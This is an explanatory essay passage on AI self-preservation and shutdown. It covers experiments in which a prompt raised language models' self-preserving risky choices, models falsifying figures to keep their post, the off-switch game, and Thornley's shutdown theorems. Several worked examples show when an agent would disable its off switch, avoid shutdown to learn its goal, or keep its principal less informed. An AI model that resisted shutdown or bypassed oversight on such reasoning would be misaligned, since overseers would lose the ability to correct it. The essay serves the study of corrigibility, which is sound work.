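In a further experiment that bears directly on the instrumental argument, Lu and colleagues added a paragraph to the scenarios saying that fulfilling its mission was the most important thing for the model, and that it could no longer help anyone once it was shut down. The share of risky choices rose from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 4.1 to 9.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 6.3 to 14.1 per cent for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning may have caused the increase, or the tone may have, since the paragraph also described a model that is shut down as a "useless entity". Lu and colleagues could also raise or lower the rate without any argument, by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the models' internal activity associated with self-preservation.

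The fact that an argument persuades a model is not evidence that the argument is sound. The models that accepted shutdown don't show that it is mistaken either, since they may have had goals that survival would not have served. The financial managers' task was to report accurate figures. A manager with that goal has a reason to keep its post to continue reporting accurately, but if it can keep the post only by falsifying the figures in every bad year, surviving does not help it report accurately in those years.

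## Agents unsure what they should want, and when they should accept being switched off

An agent that does not know its goal, or may have misunderstood it, cannot directly check whether surviving would help achieve it. Its doubt may be a reason to keep running until it finds out what it should want, but it may also be a reason to let somebody who knows more switch it off.

### Preparing for any goal

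In *Alignment is not intelligent*, a debate with the chatbot Claude, Donatas Lučiūnas argues that an intelligent agent with no goal should prepare for preferences it may have later, rather than conclude that all outcomes are equally good. It should choose the actions that prepare it for the most possible preferences, which in practice means seeking power. This also gives the agent a reason to stay on rather than destroy itself, since a destroyed agent isn't prepared for any preference.

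Lučiūnas offers this as an objection to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The objection is weak because an agent that knows it wants 32 paperclips does not have the doubt Lučiūnas describes. The argument is more interesting as advice to an agent that is in doubt, but it then also depends on the agent caring about goals it might have, and on survival helping those goals more than it harms them.

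An agent with no preferences has no reason to prepare for anything. If it prefers to be ready for a future goal, that preference is already a goal, and someone or something had to give it to the agent. A robot does have a reason to prepare if its utility function is "whatever the principal wants" and it does not yet know what that is, because it already cares about each goal the principal may have, in proportion to that goal's probability.

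A goal that the agent only expects to acquire is different. In *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, Lučiūnas considers an agent that wants cups but knows it will want paperclips from 1 January. One reply there is that an agent with a single consistent preference, for cups before that date and paperclips after it, could set an exchange rate between the two and calculate what to make. Otherwise it might see itself as two agents, one of which ends when the year does. Suppose it has ten units of material, each of which makes one cup now or two paperclips in January. If a paperclip counts for as much as a cup, it should save all ten units. If only cups count, it should make ten cups and leave no material for its successor. It would also have a reason to block the change of goal, like the realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues studied.

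An agent that cares about all its possible goals must consider how strongly each one favours or opposes its survival, not only how many favour it. Suppose a robot has one of four goals, each equally likely. Its survival is worth 1 under each of three goals and −10 under the fourth, which is to use as little electricity as possible. The expected value of survival is then (3 × 1 − 10)/4, or −1.75. This calculation also assumes that utilities under different goals can be compared, which may have no principled basis. The possibility of an unknown goal that gives survival infinite value does not justify survival, because an equally unknown goal could give infinite value to the agent's ending.

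The argument for survival is much stronger if the agent can find out which goal it has. A robot that learns within a day that it should be saving electricity can then switch itself off, and loses perhaps 0.1 instead of 10. The expected value of survival is now (3 × 1 − 0.1)/4, or about 0.73. This gain is option value, and it depends on the robot learning its goal. If the principal already knows the goal, the robot may do best to let the principal decide.

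### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants whatever its human principal wants. The robot has a plan worth U to the principal. The principal knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents this by having Nature move first and draw U at random. The robot then has three options:

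- Act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the plan and wait. The principal either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational principal who knows U approves the plan if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth whichever is larger, U or 0. The expected values of the three options are

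act: E[U]

switch itself off: 0

defer: E[max(U, 0)]

For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both U's average and 0. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the maintenance robot could reach a jammed valve quickly by draining a reservoir. With probability 0.6 the principal has no use for the water, and the plan is worth 40. With probability 0.4 the principal needs it, and the plan is worth −50. Acting is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4. Switching itself off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24, because the principal will stop the plan if they need the water.

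The robot gains from deferring only because the principal's choice depends on U. If the switch let the plan go ahead at random 60 per cent of the time, regardless of U, deferring would be worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. A robot that is certain of U also gains nothing from deferring. If it is sure that the plan is worth 4 and sees any chance that the principal will press the switch by mistake, it should bypass the switch.

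The same calculation explains why the robot has no reason to switch itself off. Suppose it becomes 90 per cent sure that the principal needs the water. Acting is now worth −41 and switching itself off is still worth 0, but deferring is worth 0.1 × 40 = 4. A robot that strongly suspects its plan is harmful should still ask, since it loses nothing by asking and the principal might approve. Deferring and switching itself off are equal only if the robot is certain that the plan is not good. If waiting for the answer reduced the value of deferring by 5, however, deferring would be worth −1 and the robot should give up the plan without asking.

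### When the principal makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has a clear idea of what it should do and the toddler does not.

How many mistakes can a robot put up with? Let G be the expected gain from the cases in which the plan is good, and B the expected harm from the cases in which it is bad. Acting is then worth G − B. If the principal gives the wrong answer with probability e in either kind of case, deferring is worth (1 − e)G − eB. This is better than acting if e is below B/(G + B), and better than switching off if e is below G/(G + B). The robot should therefore defer when

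e < min(G, B)/(G + B)

In the reservoir example G is 24 and B is 20, so the limit is 20/44, or about 45 per cent. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an AI assistant, Rob, that is unsure whether its user, Alice, would like an expensive hotel. The table includes two versions of this case, in which Alice's utility is spread evenly over a range:

| What the agent believes about U | Act | Defer to a perfect principal | Highest error rate at which it should defer |
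|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir: 40 with probability 0.6, otherwise −50 | 4 | 24 | 45% |
| Hotel: anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Hotel: anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Reservoir: 40 with probability 0.1, otherwise −50 | −41 | 4 | 8% |

An agent that is already confident has little to learn from the principal, so a small chance of a misleading answer is enough to make it stop asking. In the third row, Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. If she gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob should book without asking. Neth's reasons why an answer might mislead include a noisy channel, lying and self-deception.

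The last row is an exception to the result that the robot never has a reason to switch itself off. If the principal errs more than 8 per cent of the time, acting and deferring are both worth less than 0, so the robot does better to switch itself off, which is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that the robot switches itself off with a principal who errs mostly when little is at stake. But the game gives the same value to pausing and to dropping the plan. A robot that can leave the reservoir alone and clear other valves with its wrench therefore has a reason to drop the plan but no reason to burn out its processor.

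For beliefs that follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a formula for the advantage of deferring over the best alternative:

advantage = σ²S − |μ|C

Here μ is the plan's expected value and σ² is the variance of the robot's belief. C is the probability that the principal overrules what the robot would otherwise do. S measures how much the chance of approval rises, on average, as the plan gets better, so it is zero if the switch is pressed at random. The robot has more reason to defer when it is in doubt and the principal is discerning, and more reason to go ahead when it has a firm opinion.

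A designer might respond by making the robot less sure of its principal's wishes, but a robot that discounts good evidence about those wishes will choose worse plans. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

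Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Good's theorem about free information, on which the off-switch result is modelled, assumes that the agent can still choose after it learns something, but a deferring agent has to do whatever the principal says. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob expects 39.7 from asking Alice and obeying her. If it can hear her answer and then decide, it expects 40, because it will book the hotel whatever she says. The theorem therefore gives an agent a reason to listen to its principal, but the agent may still ignore the answer.

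Neth points out that an agent using Buchak's risk-weighted rule can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it. An agent that is unsure it will update its beliefs correctly can have the same preference. This doubt seems reasonable for any real machine, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable.

Refusing to defer is sometimes right, because if Rob's confidence is justified, obeying a garbled "no" leaves Alice worse off on average. But designers want an off switch partly because the robot's beliefs may be badly wrong. A robot that is mistakenly 99.9 per cent sure that nobody needs the water will calculate, correctly given its beliefs, that it should drain the reservoir without asking. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right utility function. Neth objects that they now have to specify the right prior, which is presumably just as hard.

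### When each side knows something the other does not

The principal in the original game knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep a rational human who wants the same thing as the AI. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

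| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, a person with version 1.0 refuses because the average payoff is −1, while a person with version 2.0 approves because it is +2. The overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI and the person can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and requests approval only for modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and so approves it on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is higher than under any other pair of policies. The AI bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is rational and the two have no conflict of interest.

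Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make every decision without lowering the expected payoff. The AI can therefore always wait if the person is better informed, and never needs to wait if it is better informed itself, even though the person is rational. In the file-deletion example, if the AI could tell the person which type of code it had, it could always wait, and the expected payoff would be 2.

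It seems to follow that giving the person more information should make the AI defer more, but Garber and colleagues show that it can do the opposite. In a second version of the example, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI's best policy is to always wait, which has an expected payoff of 1. If the person can see the whole number, always waiting has an expected payoff of 7/6, but running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B has one of 8/6. The extra information helps mainly in judging type B code, so the AI can ask only about that type.

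Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one more message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the person draws no conclusion from being asked, giving them more information can also lower the expected payoff, and the AI would then have an incentive to keep them less informed.

In all these games, bypassing the person maximizes the payoff that the agent and the person share. Garber and colleagues think this may still be worrying, because a payoff function may leave out some of what the person cares about. The games assume a single round and free feedback, so they show that an incentive to bypass the switch can exist, but not how common it would be.

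### When the agent has nothing left to learn

The off-switch game lasts for one decision, and the robot can learn only from the principal's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

In its example, an AI has three candidate utility functions and believes that its programmers know which is correct. It starts to pursue one of them and sees the programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that it chose wrongly, and that the other two are now equally likely. Suppose that its options have these values under whichever of the two is correct:

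| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Keep running and pursue a compromise between the two | 4 |
| Shut down and let the programmers pursue the correct one | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is correct, then pursue it | 10 |

With only the first two options, the AI accepts shutdown, even though the programmers achieve less than it could. With the third option added, it resists if it has a better than 70 per cent chance of identifying the right function, assuming that pursuing the wrong one is worth 0. The possibility of learning later gives it a reason to resist, as it gave Lučiūnas's agent a reason to survive.

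If the designer makes the AI's doubt impossible to resolve, an AI that expects no further evidence will average over the remaining possible utility functions and pursue the result like any fixed goal. And if the programmers' behaviour reveals nothing about the correct utility function, the AI has no reason to think they would pursue it better than it would.

Whether such resistance does any harm depends on what the AI ends up believing. If its prior includes the principal's real utility function and the evidence leads it to that function, an AI that avoids shutdown to pursue it is doing what the principal wants. Arbital accepts this, but notes that nobody knows how to write down a prior that would reliably lead an AI to the right function. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite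 colour. The AI might ask which colour that is, but no answer would make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

The objection is therefore strongest when doubt is meant to guard against the designer having specified the goal wrongly. It is weaker when the robot's principal will know more than the robot does for as long as the robot is in service. A repair robot that can find out who needs the reservoir only by asking has no third option.

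Arbital suggests looking for an agent that believes its reasoning about its goal will go wrong whatever evidence it collects, with shutting down as the one exception. It compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a reliable predictor tells a traveller that whichever of two cities they choose will be the fatal one. Ordinary Bayesian agents do not reason this way, because they expect to make better decisions after updating on more evidence. Arbital offers the idea only as a direction for research.

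### Three theorems about shutdown buttons

An agent's attitude to shutdown may come from ordinary preferences over what happens, rather than from uncertainty about what it should want. Thornley asks what an agent with such preferences will do about a shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These choices change the probability that the button is pressed, but not what follows if it is pressed or if it isn't.

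Suppose that the probability of a press is 0.5 if the robot leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it interferes to prevent a press and 0.9 if it interferes to cause one. The robot values staying on at 6 and shutting down at 5:

| Choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9 |
| Leave | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 |
| Cause | 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1 |

If the two values were swapped, the robot would try to cause a press. Thornley's First Theorem shows this without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. Among other conditions, the agent must think at least one step ahead, have transitive preferences, want a higher chance of whatever it prefers, and have no objection to interfering with the button in itself.

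An agent could avoid interfering with its shutdown if it had no preference about it. The Second Theorem shows how hard this is for an agent with complete preferences, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that may discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with 4 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 5 facts to the same long run. Each short run can therefore be matched by indifference with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, the agent is indifferent in at most 6 and has a preference in at least 30.

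Interfering with a shutdown button takes time and energy, which might deter an agent. The Third Theorem shows that patience makes an agent more willing to interfere anyway. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and does not care whether it shuts down at the start of the second period or after finding nothing in it. It will give up 50 facts in the first period to avoid being shut down before the second. More patient agents will sacrifice more, but an agent with no patience would be of little use.

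Thornley considers whether designers could solve the problem by training an agent to violate one of the conditions. They could train it to dislike interfering with the button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or drop its aversion when enough was at stake. They could make it impatient, which would make it somewhat less useful. They could also give it incomplete preferences. An agent with a preferential gap between two options prefers neither, even after one is slightly improved, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer the improved one. The fact-finder could then prefer more facts in runs of equal length and have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley was still exploring this idea, and found no condition that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate in a way that would clearly keep it safe to shut down.

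The robot in the off-switch game leaves its switch alone, even though it maximises expected utility and so has complete preferences. The First Theorem does not apply to it because its choice affects more than the probability of a press. If it leaves the switch working and the principal does not press it, the plan is worth 40. If it disables the switch, the plan also goes ahead in the bad cases and is worth only 4 on average. Once the robot has learned everything the principal could tell it, this difference disappears and the theorem applies. A fully updated agent is therefore in the same position as an agent with a fixed goal, and will interfere with the switch if it has any preference about shutdown and interfering has a small enough downside.

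### Destroying itself, allowing shutdown and resisting it

Let U now stand for the value to the principal of keeping the robot in service, with the same numbers as for the reservoir plan. The robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it has understood its job, in which case its future work is worth 40, and a 0.4 chance that it has not, in which case it will do 50 worth of damage:

| What the robot does | Who decides whether it continues | Expected value |
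|---|---|---|
| Destroys itself | The robot | 0 |
| Tricks the principal into pressing the switch | In effect, the robot | 0 |
| Disables the switch | The robot | 4 |
| Leaves the switch alone | The principal | 24 |

Destroying itself and allowing shutdown may both end with the robot switched off, but they use different information. A robot that destroys itself acts on its own beliefs, which it has reason to doubt, while one that leaves the switch alone uses the principal's knowledge and keeps running in the cases where it should. An agent that seeks shutdown as a final goal is not accepting shutdown in this sense, because it wants the switch pressed whether or not the principal has a reason to press it.

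Shutdown is also easier to correct than self-destruction, since a principal who switches the robot off by mistake can often switch it on again. Suppose a mistaken shutdown then loses only a tenth of the value of the robot's work. An agent as confident as Rob in the third row of the earlier table should defer as long as its principal errs less than about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent when a mistaken shutdown loses all of that value. Designers who want a confident agent to accept shutdown can therefore make shutdown easier to reverse, as well as making the agent less confident.

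Resisting shutdown can be harder to undo than accepting it. If the robot has misunderstood its job and disables its off switch, the principal may have no other way to stop the damage.

A robot can also ask before it destroys itself. If it plans to free a valve with the surge, U is what the open valve is worth to the principal minus whatever the principal loses with the robot. The robot may know better than anyone how likely the surge is to work, but only the principal knows whether "as fast as possible" was meant to allow losing the robot. As in the file-deletion example, neither has all the relevant information, so the robot should report the odds when it asks.
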